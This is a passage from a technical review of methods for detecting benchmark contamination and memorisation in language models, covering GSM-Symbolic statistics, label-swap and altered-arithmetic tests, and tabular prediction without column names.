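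Fisher's test also ignores the pairing, so it can miss real drops. Ivanova and colleagues didn't have the results for individual questions and say an analysis by template would be better. When they looked at seven models from different families together, they found weak evidence of a general drop. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 when they used the largest model in each family and 0.078 when they used the smallest.

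They suggest that scores may drop because the variants are harder, as well as because of contamination. In the toy problem, the original total of 62 and answer of 14 both lie outside the template's ranges, so the template can't produce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated the effect of the larger numbers by measuring how often two models got simple additions right. For Phi-3.5 mini, the chance of getting all three calculations right was 86.6% with ranges that include the original values and 82.1% with the template's ranges. This difference of 4.5 points is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates are for a single template, and the models did the additions in isolation, so the results show that the effect is possible but not how large it is across the benchmark.

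Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in a later version of their paper. They had used a one-sample t-test to check whether the average of the 50 variant scores differed from the score on the original questions, and the differences were significant for nearly all the models they plotted. They concede that the differences would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, a person either understands a problem and solves every version of it or doesn't and fails every version, so an ideal reasoner's results should hardly vary. They show that Gemma 2 9B, by contrast, sometimes solved a problem but failed it when they changed the names. They leave it to readers to decide which assumptions are better.

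Their reply defends a claim about reasoning, but it doesn't help to show that the models had memorised the original questions. The t-test assumes that the original score has no sampling error. For Phi-3.5 mini, the average over 50 sets has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so any score more than 1 point away from it counts as significantly different. But scores on individual variant sets typically differ from the average by about 3 points. If a randomly chosen variant set replaced the original questions, its score would count as significantly different about three times out of four, even though no model had seen it before.

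A fairer test is whether the score on the original questions would stand out among the scores on the variant sets. Gemma 2 9B's score on the originals is 2.6 standard deviations above its average on the variants, which would rarely happen by chance. Phi-3.5 mini's is 1.7 standard deviations above, which isn't unusual enough to rule out chance. So Mirzadeh and colleagues' test is too lenient and Fisher's test is too strict.

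### The 2026 re-evaluation

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models, which gave them each model's result on every question. They could therefore use a generalised linear mixed model, which handles both pairing and clustering.

The method estimates a separate baseline difficulty for each of the 100 templates. It then estimates a single shift, which is how much the odds of a right answer change, on average, when a question is a variant and not the original. Because every template has its own baseline, the method in effect compares each original with its own variants. In symbols,

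log-odds of a right answer = baseline of the template + *b* × (1 for a variant, 0 for an original).

To measure the uncertainty in the shift *b*, the researchers drew 100 templates at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and re-estimated *b*. They did this 2,000 times for each model. If nearly all the estimates are negative, the drop probably doesn't depend on which templates happened to be in the benchmark.

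Clustering turned out to be strong. For 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma 2 27B got either every version right or every version wrong.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop. Twenty tests at the 5% level will produce about one significant result by chance, so Długosz and colleagues also corrected for multiple tests. After the correction, only Phi-2's 20-point drop was still significant.

They conclude that the effect is much less common than Mirzadeh and colleagues implied. But with only 100 original questions, the test can easily miss a drop of 5 points, so a non-significant result doesn't mean there was no drop. In their results, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. The models answered the same questions and many are closely related, so their results aren't independent. Still, the pattern suggests that these models found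 the variants somewhat harder than the original questions, whatever the reason.

### Larger numbers in the variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues considered whether harder arithmetic could explain the drops. They acknowledged that the variants have more three-digit answers but argued that models handle numbers of this size well. In Gemma 2 9B's solutions, 98.9% of the calculations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. In a problem with four calculations, this difference would lower the chance of getting them all right by about 2 points, roughly a quarter of the model's 8-point drop.

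Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the original questions with those in the variants and found a clear shift towards larger ones. At the cut-off where the two cumulative distributions differed most, the share of numbers at or below it was 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

To control for this, they scored every question by the size of its numbers, adding up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in the text. The original toy problem has the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62, so its score is 1.5 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.8, or about 5.1. The variant with 71, 47, 30 and 238 scores 7.4. They added this score to the mixed model, which then estimates the shift for variants as if their numbers were as large as those in the originals.

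The table shows the eight models with a significant drop. An odds ratio of 0.5 means the odds of a right answer are half as high on a variant as on the original, and 1 means no difference.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, controlling for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
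| Gemma 2B | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| Gemma 2 9B (base) | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Llama 3 8B (base) | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| Gemma 7B (chat) | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

Długosz and colleagues emphasise that the drop is no longer significant for half of these models, but the odds ratios are more mixed. For Phi-3.5 mini, larger numbers seem to explain a good part of the drop, as Ivanova and colleagues had suspected. Gemma 2B's estimate hardly changed and only just lost significance. For Gemma 2 9B, Mathstral and Llama 3 8B, number size explains none or almost none of the drop.

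In another experiment, Długosz and colleagues spared the models the arithmetic by rewriting the demonstrations so that they answered with a short Python program, which a computer then ran. Phi-2's 20-point drop disappeared. It scored 63% to 66% on the original questions and 64% to 67% on the variants, depending on the version of the prompt.

Phi-2's drop disappeared under the new format because its score on the variants rose by about 25 points, while its score on the original questions rose only slightly. If recall had raised the score on the originals, and the new format had prevented that recall, that score should have fallen. Slips in arithmetic with larger numbers explain the drop better than memorised answers do, so the clearest drop in the re-evaluation is poor evidence of overfitting.

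For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, Długosz and colleagues see no explanation for the drop other than patterns learned from the training data, because it was only significant with the original prompt. They may be right, but one result for Gemma 2 9B counts against this. When the prompt asked the model to list the given quantities before solving the problem, its score rose from 61% to 71% on the variants and from 69% to 72% on the originals. The gap shrank because the model got better at the variants. It may have had trouble keeping track of the quantities in the less familiar versions, which isn't the same as having memorised the originals.

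The re-evaluation covers only open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The two smallest drops in the original study's OpenAI results, for GPT-4o and o1-mini, are too small to need an explanation.

### Adding irrelevant clauses

The largest accuracy drops in GSM-Symbolic came from adding to each problem a clause that Mirzadeh and colleagues considered irrelevant, rather than from changing the numbers. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The right answer is 190, but Llama 3 8B and o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% on the ordinary variants to 63.1%, and o1-preview's fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that these drops are far too large to be due to chance.

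Such a drop isn't evidence of memorisation, because the clause can change how a solver reads the question. People usually mention a detail for a reason, so the solver may reasonably assume that small kiwis don't count.

A March 2026 rerun with Claude Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o supports this explanation. The original questions with irrelevant clauses weren't public, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, 945 of which were usable. At first, accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and kept only the 117 questions that passed. One rejected clause said that three of a player's baskets had later been reclassified as two-pointers, which could well change the total. On the remaining questions, accuracy was only 0 to 2 points lower with the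 clauses than without them, a difference that could easily be chance.

GPT-4o was also in the original study, so progress between models can't explain why its drop vanished. The size of the remaining effect is less certain, because the standard error is 2 points with 117 questions and 95% accuracy, and the clauses that passed the ambiguity check may have been the easiest to ignore. A second AI judge would have kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, so their classifications of ambiguity often differed, but the drop was indistinguishable from zero under either judge's selection.

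### Giving the original answer to the altered question

A wrong answer to an altered question can have many causes, such as a slip in arithmetic or a misread sentence, but it is much stronger evidence of memorisation if it matches the correct answer to the original question. For example, if a model answers 14, the original answer, to the version of the toy problem where the right answer is 90, it has very likely memorised the 14.

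In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted such answers. They tested three versions of Qwen that had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, using 250 GSM8K problems in English and ten other languages. These models normally write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but they could often solve a problem even when the prompt left no room for it. The researchers wanted to know whether the models had memorised the answers.

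They took the problems that a model had solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each so that the answer should change. They then checked how often the model still gave the old answer. The figures are for English:

| Model size | Old answer, without written reasoning | Old answer, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 31% | 25% |
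| 14 billion parameters | 27% | 16% |
| 32 billion parameters | 32% | 20% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised the problems but mostly worked out the answers anew.

The true rate of recall is probably much lower than these figures. About 10% of the altered questions had the same answer as before, so a model that gave the old answer to one of them was correct. With written reasoning, that could account for roughly 40% to 60% of the matches, depending on the model. The models also had ten attempts at each question, and one match was enough for a question to count. If a model gives the old answer in 2% of its attempts, it will do so at least once in ten attempts 18% of the time. The researchers also tested only problems that the models could solve without written reasoning, which are the ones where memorisation is most likely.

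The results in other languages also suggest that recall isn't the whole explanation. In Swahili, the smallest model gave the old answer to 52% of the altered questions when it couldn't reason in writing. Swahili versions of GSM8K are surely much rarer online than the English original, so there should be less recall. The model may have overlooked the change or guessed. However, it could also have recalled the English answer, and the few problems it could solve in Swahili may have been the ones it had memorised best.

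Liu and colleagues also reworded the questions without changing the numbers. With written reasoning, the models solved 99% to 100% of the reworded English questions. The researchers take this as evidence against memorisation, but it only rules out the kind that depends on the exact wording. Because the answers stayed the same, a model that recognised a reworded problem could still have recalled its answer.

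A model may give the original answer to a changed problem for reasons other than recall. To measure how often this happens, evaluators can write new problems, change one number in each, and count how often the model gives the answer to the original version, which it never saw. The original answer is evidence of recall only if it appears more often on the public benchmark than on these new problems. Evaluators should also check that each change alters the correct answer, and report how often the model gives the original answer in a single attempt.

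### Harder problems

GSM8K is now too easy to reveal much about the strongest models. If a model solves 95% of new problems, memorising the test set can raise its score by at most 5 points. GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the GSM-Symbolic variants, so the gap between that and its GSM8K score would be small whether it had memorised all of the test set or none of it. Phi-2 scored 41% on the variants, so memorisation could have raised its score much more. When a strong model has no gap, its GSM8K score is about right, but its training data may still have included the test problems.

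Evaluators therefore need problems that models often fail. One approach is to write each question as a small program that generates new numbers for every test, so that no version is used twice. According to Zhang and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues did this in 2024 for MATH, a harder set of problems, and their results suggest substantial contamination even in the leading models of the time. As with GSM-Symbolic, though, new numbers can make a problem harder as well as unfamiliar. The method also produces only small variations on existing problems, whereas newly written ones can differ in every respect.

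Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about competition problems. They used the 2024 and 2025 questions from AIME, a US maths competition for strong school students, and cut off the models' written reasoning at different points before asking for the answer. A model that had memorised the final answers should be able to give them early on. In English, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged across all the cut-off points, was 75% on the school problems but only 18% on the AIME problems. This suggests that the model could recall few of the AIME answers directly, though it could still have memorised parts of the solutions that only help once it starts to write them out.

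## Whether the examples in the prompt teach the task or prompt recall

Demonstrations usually raise a model's accuracy. If they come from a well-known dataset, they also show the model which dataset the question is from, and that may help it recall the answer. People tend to conclude that the model learned the task from the demonstrations, but some of the gain may come from recall. Researchers have tried to separate these effects by changing what the demonstrations contain.

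### Completing benchmark items with up to 200 demonstrations

Golchin and colleagues tested whether demonstrations lead GPT-4 to recall memorised text, using four datasets that were probably in its training data. The task in WNLI and RTE is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. TREC contains questions sorted by the kind of answer they require, and DBpedia contains summaries of Wikipedia articles sorted by topic.

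The experiment used 200 items from each dataset's training split, each cut in two. GPT-4 received the first part and the label and had to supply the rest, much as in guided completion. The prompt also contained 0, 25, 50, 100 or 200 complete items from the same dataset as demonstrations. An exact or nearly exact match counted as memorised.

Without demonstrations, GPT-4 reproduced 11% to 16.5% of the items, depending on the dataset. This rose to 18% to 63.5% with 25 or 50 demonstrations, and to 24% to 75% with 100 or 200. When the researchers left the labels out of the demonstrations, the match rates stayed about the same on three datasets, but on WNLI the rate with 200 demonstrations fell by 22.5 points.

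These figures probably overstate how much memorised text the demonstrations brought out. The prompts had no instruction, so without demonstrations GPT-4 had little indication that it should complete the fragment. Golchin and colleagues also tried adding an instruction that named the dataset and asked for an exact completion. The instruction helped mainly when there were no demonstrations, which suggests that the demonstrations worked partly by showing GPT-4 what to do.

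On WNLI, which had the highest match rate, a model can also work out many of the completions from the format, as in the earlier cat example. The second sentence typically repeats a clause from the first with a name in place of the pronoun, and the label indicates whether that name is the right one. Without the label, the model would have to guess which name to use, and WNLI is the dataset where removing the labels lowered the match rate.

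TREC provides better evidence of recall. GPT-4 completed "How many cubic feet of space does a" with "gallon of water occupy?", which the dataset's format doesn't reveal. Its match rate on TREC levelled off at around 40% after the first 25 demonstrations. However, Golchin and colleagues tested only datasets that GPT-4 had probably seen, so there is no baseline for how often it would produce a match by guessing.

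### Does recall explain the gain in accuracy?

Golchin and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the labels of the same items, with the same numbers of demonstrations. The correlation between accuracy and the match rate ranged from 0.88 to 1.00 on WNLI, TREC and DBpedia, depending on the dataset and the prompt's contents. On RTE it was negative (−0.30 to −0.55), because accuracy fell with more demonstrations while the match rate rose to 24%. The researchers conclude that when demonstrations improve accuracy, the improvement is closely tied to memorisation.

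Each correlation is based on only five points, one for each number of demonstrations. With five independent points, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and the lowest of the three datasets' correlations is barely above that. The points also aren't independent, since they all come from the same 200 items and the longer prompts contain the demonstrations from the shorter ones.

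A high correlation can also come from a single jump. Suppose the match rate is 15% without demonstrations and 40%, 41%, 40% and 40% with them, while accuracy is 60% without them and 75%, 74%, 76% and 75% with them. The correlation is 0.99, but only because both quantities rose when the prompt first included demonstrations. They could have risen for different reasons, since the demonstrations might trigger recall of the dataset's text and, separately, show what the labels mean.

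Golchin and colleagues also report how much of the variation in accuracy memorisation can explain, and they attribute the entire improvement on WNLI to it. With two quantities, this share is normally the square of their correlation, so it adds no evidence about causes. On WNLI, memorisation and accuracy also have an obvious common cause, because working out what a pronoun refers to helps with both tasks.

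The researchers found that GPT-4 was more accurate on the items it could reproduce than on the others in nearly all conditions, even without demonstrations. Recall could explain this, but the reproduced items may simply be easier. Completing an item's text also doesn't show that the model has memorised its label, since the prompt for the completion test usually supplied the label. Following individual items as the number of demonstrations grows would be more informative. If demonstrations work through recall, the items GPT-4 starts to answer correctly should tend to be the ones it starts to reproduce.

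*Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can learn at least simple patterns from a prompt without recalling anything. Its tasks use sequences of randomly chosen words, which almost certainly don't occur in any training data. In one task, the model has to identify which of two words appears in a sequence and give the arbitrary label that the demonstrations assign to that word. Pythia 12B, an open model, was right 99.4% of the time when the sequence contained no other words, but only 66.9% of the time with ten extra words. In a simpler task of continuing a repeated random sequence, the models did worse when the words were rarer in ordinary text, so even this ability depends partly on the training data.

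Niu and colleagues conclude from their results that in-context learning is not only memorisation, but they don't dispute the evidence of contamination. A model that can learn from a prompt may still recall the answers to a benchmark it saw in training.

### Real, random and arbitrary labels

Pan and colleagues define the difference between recognising a familiar task and learning a new one by whether the pairing of texts and labels matters. In task recognition, the model sees from the texts and the set of labels that the task is, say, to judge film reviews, and it doesn't matter which label goes with which text. For a test input *x* and answer *y*, this means that

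P(*y* | *x*, demonstrations as pairs) = P(*y* | *x*, the texts and the labels separately).

In task learning, the model uses the pairs to work out a relation between texts and labels that it didn't know before. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing the labels. Here are some invented film reviews with four kinds of labels:

| Demonstration | Real | Random | Arbitrary | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
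| A warm and funny film. | positive | negative | 1 | negative |
| Two hours of boredom. | negative | negative | 0 | positive |
| I would happily see it again. | positive | positive | 1 | negative |
| The plot makes no sense. | negative | positive | 0 | positive |

With random labels, the model can only recognise the task, because the pairs contain no useful information. It has to use the pairs when the labels are arbitrary, because nothing else indicates that 1 stands for a good review. Pan and colleagues reassigned the arbitrary labels for every prompt because models tend to associate "0" with negative reviews.

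The experiments covered GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points better than guessing when given eight demonstrations. But accuracy hardly improved with larger models or more demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly, while large ones improved steadily with more demonstrations. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 demonstrations to match their accuracy with real labels.

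Large models can therefore learn something from the pairs, but it may be very little. A model that already knows how to tell good reviews from bad ones only has to learn that 1 means "good". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. Arbitrary labels also don't rule out recall of the test items. A model that has memorised that a review is positive can still use that knowledge once it has learned what the new labels mean.

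Measurements inside a model have the same problem. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) measures task learning by how strongly a model favours the correct label over the task's other labels. A model that had memorised the correct label would also favour it, so this measure can't separate learning from recall.

### Swapping the labels

Swapped labels make the demonstrations contradict what the model already knows. Suppose a model classifies 90% of film reviews correctly when the demonstrations have their real labels. The evaluator then swaps "positive" and "negative" in every demonstration and asks the model to classify a new review, "A joyless film". If the model follows the demonstrations, it should answer "positive".

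| How the model answers | Agreement with the original labels | Agreement with the swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| It has memorised every original label and ignores the swap | 100% | 0% |
| It judges the reviews as usual and ignores the swap | 90% | 10% |
| It guesses | 50% | 50% |
| It learns the swap and otherwise judges as usual | 10% | 90% |

If the model follows the label swap in a share *s* of cases and its normal accuracy is *a*, its expected agreement with the swapped labels is *sa* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *a*). A score of 10% can mean that the model followed the swap almost perfectly, if the study scores against the original labels, or that it ignored the swap, if the study scores against the swapped labels.

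*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) swaps the labels in the prompt's examples but scores answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the swap scores lower. Small models largely ignored the swap, and their scores stayed about the same. The large GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 mostly followed it, and its score fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Training a model to follow instructions made it rely more on the usual meanings of the labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow a swap.

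Later studies disagree about whether small models can learn a swap. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that they can't. His main evidence is that the "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. This rate counts answers that match both the original and the swapped label. No answer can match both, because the two labels always differ, so the rate would be zero even for a model that had learned the swap perfectly.

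His other figures are more useful. With eight demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of the film reviews in the SST-2 dataset correctly when the labels were real. When the labels were swapped, 52.6% of its answers matched the swapped labels. Under the formula above, the model would get this result if it followed the swap about 53% of the time, but guessing would give nearly the same result. Either way, the demonstrations clearly affected its answers.

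The prompt may also have made the model less likely to follow the swapped demonstrations, because they contradicted its opening instruction to classify each review as positive or negative. A model that followed the instruction would appear not to have learned from the demonstrations. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) describes a design that separates the two influences by changing the written definitions of the labels and the labels in the demonstrations independently. If the answers change with the demonstration labels while the definitions stay fixed, the demonstration pairs themselves have an effect.

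Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, reached a more positive conclusion about seven models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, all of which did better on swapped labels with demonstrations than without. But if the score without demonstrations was also based on the swapped labels, any model that knew the task would have scored very low, and demonstrations that only confused it could have raised its score towards chance. The improvement shows that the demonstrations changed the answers, but not that the models fully learned the new relation.

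Swapped labels also seem to be harder to learn than the usual ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that models usually did significantly worse with swapped labels, even with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that a model needed many more demonstrations to learn swapped labels for financial news than to adopt a persona. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to answer "no" when a series of steps led back to the starting point and "yes" when it didn't. The model struggled with demonstrations alone but did much better after training on the task.

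Models can resist swapped labels without having memorised any test items, because a model that has never seen a particular review may still have learned what "positive" means. To detect the influence of memorised labels, evaluators could check whether models follow the swap less often on datasets they have seen than on unseen datasets of the same kind. Even then, a model could recall the original label and reverse it, so a high score with swapped labels doesn't prove that the items were new to it.

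### Changing the rules of arithmetic

Researchers can also use demonstrations to teach a rule that contradicts something every model knows. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses prompts such as this one:

```
4+3=8
3+2=6
6+0=7
3+3=7
1+0=
```

Every answer in the examples is one higher than the ordinary sum, so the next should be 2. If a model answers 1, it has probably used ordinary addition instead of following the examples. That error suggests recall, as does giving the original answer to an altered maths problem.

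O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, generated such tests automatically from the calculations in GSM8K's solutions. They used nine altered rules, such as adding a constant to each result, reversing the digits of every number, or using "+" for multiplication. Each of their five test sets contained 405 questions. The table shows how often models were right when they had to infer the rule from the demonstrations:

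| Model | No demonstrations | 8 | 64 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.0% | 29.1% | 34.7% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.8% | 40.9% | 46.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.8% | 40.3% | 44.3% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.8% | 73.7% | 83.8% | 87.7% |

The models scored almost 20% without demonstrations because the ordinary answer is sometimes also correct under the new rule. For example, 2 + 2 is 4 even if "+" means "times". When O'Brien and colleagues removed these questions, no model scored above 0.4% without demonstrations, so GPT-5's increase to 87.7% must come mostly from the prompt.

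Some of the errors arise because one or two demonstrations often fit several rules, and a model can answer incorrectly by choosing a rule that fits them but differs from the one the researchers intended. O'Brien and colleagues checked for this by turning the models' explanations into programs and running them on the demonstrations. Counting these alternative rules as correct raised GPT-5's accuracy by up to 59 points with a single demonstration, but made almost no difference with 16 or more.

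Most models did better when the prompt stated the rule. Given the rule and no demonstrations, Qwen2.5 72B was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 51.3% when it had to infer the rule from 512 demonstrations. It could apply most of the rules, so its main difficulty was inferring them from examples.

To measure how much ordinary arithmetic interferes, the researchers compared two versions of one task. One swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" might mean multiplication, and the other replaced the symbols with letters, as in "5 A 4". With eight demonstrations, Qwen2.5 72B answered 28.8% of problems correctly with the familiar symbols and 96.4% with the letters. The model has to work out which operation each symbol stands for in both versions, so most of the difference probably comes from the symbols' usual meanings. The models also wrote out their reasoning, where it is easy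 to confuse a "+" that means "times" with an ordinary one.

A model that falls back on ordinary arithmetic is using stored knowledge, but not necessarily memory of the test. Although the calculations come from GSM8K, a model can have learned that 15 + 4 = 19 without having seen that benchmark. As with altered maths problems, the ordinary answer would suggest contamination only if models gave it more often for GSM8K's calculations than for equally difficult new ones.

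### Leaving one class out of the prompt

The tests so far change what a model can learn from the demonstrations. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, instead left out the information a model would need to learn the answer. They removed every row of one class from the prompt, kept all the other rows, and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to label the removed ones.

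With the Iris dataset, for example, the prompt might contain versicolor and virginica flowers, labelled 1 and 2, while all the test flowers are setosa, labelled 0. A standard classifier can only choose among the labels it was trained on, so it scores zero. Garnelo and Czarnecki confirmed this for eight standard methods and argue that any higher score must come from prior knowledge of the dataset.

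Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly for Iris and for a dataset of breast tumours. It also recovered many labels for Wine and for a dataset of genuine and forged banknotes. Garnelo and Czarnecki concluded that Claude had memorised these four datasets, so they left them out of their main analysis.

Some language models do behave like standard classifiers in this situation. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that all had the same label, then tested them on items from the other class. On a dog-or-cat task, Qwen3-8B never gave the missing label. When one of the eight demonstrations had that label, the model was right 42% of the time. But these models had not been trained to follow instructions, and a more capable model may detect that a label is missing.

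The wording of the prompt could have helped Claude assign label 0 without any knowledge of the dataset. In the main experiments, the instructions describe the labels as whole numbers "starting from 0" and define True as class 1 and False as class 0. If the memorisation test used the same instructions, a model that was shown only tumours with label 1 could infer that a class 0 existed, and then give label 0 to the test rows because they looked different from the rows in the prompt.

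Claude succeeded on datasets whose classes are easy to tell apart, which fits this explanation, but these are also among the best-known teaching datasets, so Claude may have memorised them. Its success on the breast tumour table is one reason to favour memorisation, because the table has 30 columns and Garnelo and Czarnecki found that Claude generally did badly on tables with many columns. However, a single column on tumour size might have been enough to show that the missing rows were different.

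If Claude did use stored knowledge, it may still not have memorised any rows. The prompts in the main experiments replaced the column names with numbers, but four measurements such as 5.1, 3.5, 1.4 and 0.2 are enough to suggest Iris. Many tutorials explain that setosa has the shortest petals and that its usual label is 0. A model that knew these two facts could label every setosa correctly. Its score would still be a poor measure of in-context learning, because it would be recalling facts about the dataset.

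Two changes to the test would help separate these explanations. Evaluators could give the classes new numbers, for example 0 for versicolor, 1 for virginica and 2 for setosa, and then leave setosa out of the examples in the prompt. A model that relied on the usual numbering would answer 0, while one that worked out the missing number would answer 2. Evaluators could also replace the test rows with invented flowers that have typical setosa measurements. If the model labelled these just as accurately, general knowledge of Iris or clues in the prompt would be enough to explain its accuracy without memorised rows.

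A model may have memorised a dataset's rows and still answer only with the labels in the prompt, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the dataset is new to it.

### Which test to use

None of these designs measures how many points recall adds to an ordinary few-shot score. They answer narrower questions:

| Question | Design | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Do demonstrations bring out memorised text? | Have the model complete old and newly written items, with and without demonstrations | Demonstrations raise the match rate more for the old items |
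| Can the model do the task once it recognises it? | Give the demonstrations random labels | Accuracy stays well above guessing |
| Does the model use the pairing of inputs and labels? | Swap the labels and remove any instruction that contradicts the swap | Most answers match the swapped labels |
| Can the model learn a rule that contradicts what it knows? | Change the rules of arithmetic and leave out questions whose answer stays the same | Correct answers replace the ordinary ones as demonstrations are added |
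| Does the model know labels that the prompt doesn't teach? | Leave out one class and renumber the others | The model gives the missing class its usual number |

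## Learning from examples when names and meaning are removed

A model that does well on a tabular dataset it has never seen can't be recalling the answers, but it may not have learned the task from the demonstrations, because column names and familiar units let it use world knowledge. To find out how much the demonstrations contribute, researchers vary whether the prompt includes them and whether the columns have meaningful names and values. The table shows what a model can use on unseen data in each case.

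| | Names and values keep their meaning | Names and values have no meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | World knowledge | Nothing, so it has to guess |
| Demonstrations | World knowledge and in-context learning | In-context learning |

### Predicting without any examples

In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) asked four models to classify table rows without demonstrations. One version of the prompt described the task and named the columns and labels. The second gave only column numbers and labels such as "Class 0". Four of the tables contain records that the models can't have seen, because the records are synthetic or were released after the newest model. On these tables, accuracy averaged 19 points lower with the second prompt. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 78.5% to 46% on a table about students.

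The models had neither memorised rows nor demonstrations, so world knowledge is the only plausible source of their success when given the names. The size of the drop without the names is less reliable, because a model has no information about which group is Class 0 and may separate the groups well but still get most answers wrong. That may be why DeepSeek-V3 fell from 89% to 34%, far below chance, on an older two-class table of brain tumours.

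A low score is uninformative if the model had neither recognisable data nor examples to use. *PHBench* (2026), which tests how well models predict which startups will raise funding, gave language models anonymised numbers and no examples. Boosted trees did much better, but they had learned from labelled data.

*Do You Even Need More Data?* (Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues, 2026) varied both the names and the number of demonstrations. Its benchmark, TabLens (formerly LLMTabBench), uses ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 24 older tables, real column names and a task description raised the scores of the four larger models by 0.08 to 0.14 with no demonstrations, but by only 0.01 to 0.03 with 64.

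Examples can replace much of the information that column names provide, so these models learned something from columns without names. However, the researchers replaced only the headings, and a value such as "Masters" is still informative under a heading such as "Column 4".

World knowledge may matter more as models improve. *VRLLM* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was substantially better than earlier models at classifying a company's transaction records without demonstrations. The prompts had descriptive column names. The records were private, so recall is unlikely to explain the improvement.

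### Accuracy in the statistical format

Bordt and colleagues' statistical format disguises the values as well as the names by turning categories into numbers and rescaling every column. In the published Iris rows, the order of the values is also reversed, so longer sepals have smaller values. Silvestri and colleagues also built table variants with meaningless names and category codes, but they kept the distribution of the values, so a model might still recognise the measurements.

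The table compares accuracy in the statistical format with accuracy in the task format, where names and units are still readable. It leaves out Spaceship Titanic, whose results differed.

| Dataset | GPT-3.5, task | GPT-3.5, statistical | GPT-4, task | GPT-4, statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (seen) | 77% | 61% | 80% | 65% |
| Adult (seen) | 75% | 70% | 79% | 63% |
| Diabetes (seen) | 70% | 68% | 73% | 62% |
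| Wine (seen) | 87% | 86% | 87% | 90% |
| Iris (seen) | 95% | 87% | 95% | 92% |
| ACS Income (unseen) | 77% | 59% | 77% | 57% |
| ICU (unseen) | 67% | 56% | 71% | 55% |
| FICO (unseen) | 61% | 60% | 68% | 59% |
| ACS Travel (unseen) | 54% | 52% | 65% | 48% |

Without readable names, GPT-4 lost an average of 15.5 points on the four unseen tables and 8.4 on the seen ones. On the unseen tables, it went from 5.5 points ahead of GPT-3.5 to 2 points behind.

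GPT-4's remaining accuracy of 63% on Adult is no better than guessing. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so always giving that answer would score higher. Even random answers in the right proportions would score about 64% (0.76² + 0.24²). On Iris and Wine, which each have three classes that are easy to tell apart, GPT-4 was still right at least 90% of the time. This shows that it can learn from 20 examples without names, at least when the pattern is clear.

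Bordt and colleagues report no such drop on Spaceship Titanic. They suggest that world knowledge is of little use there because the table describes a fictional event with fictional variables. If the names contribute little, removing them should have little effect. Llama 3.1 70B, given the same prompts, fell from 71% to 66% on this table, but from 77% to 59% on ACS Income.

A small drop doesn't always mean the names were useless. GPT-3.5 lost only 1 point on FICO and 2 on ACS Travel, both real datasets, but it had done so poorly with the names that it had little accuracy to lose.

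### A hidden rule in random data

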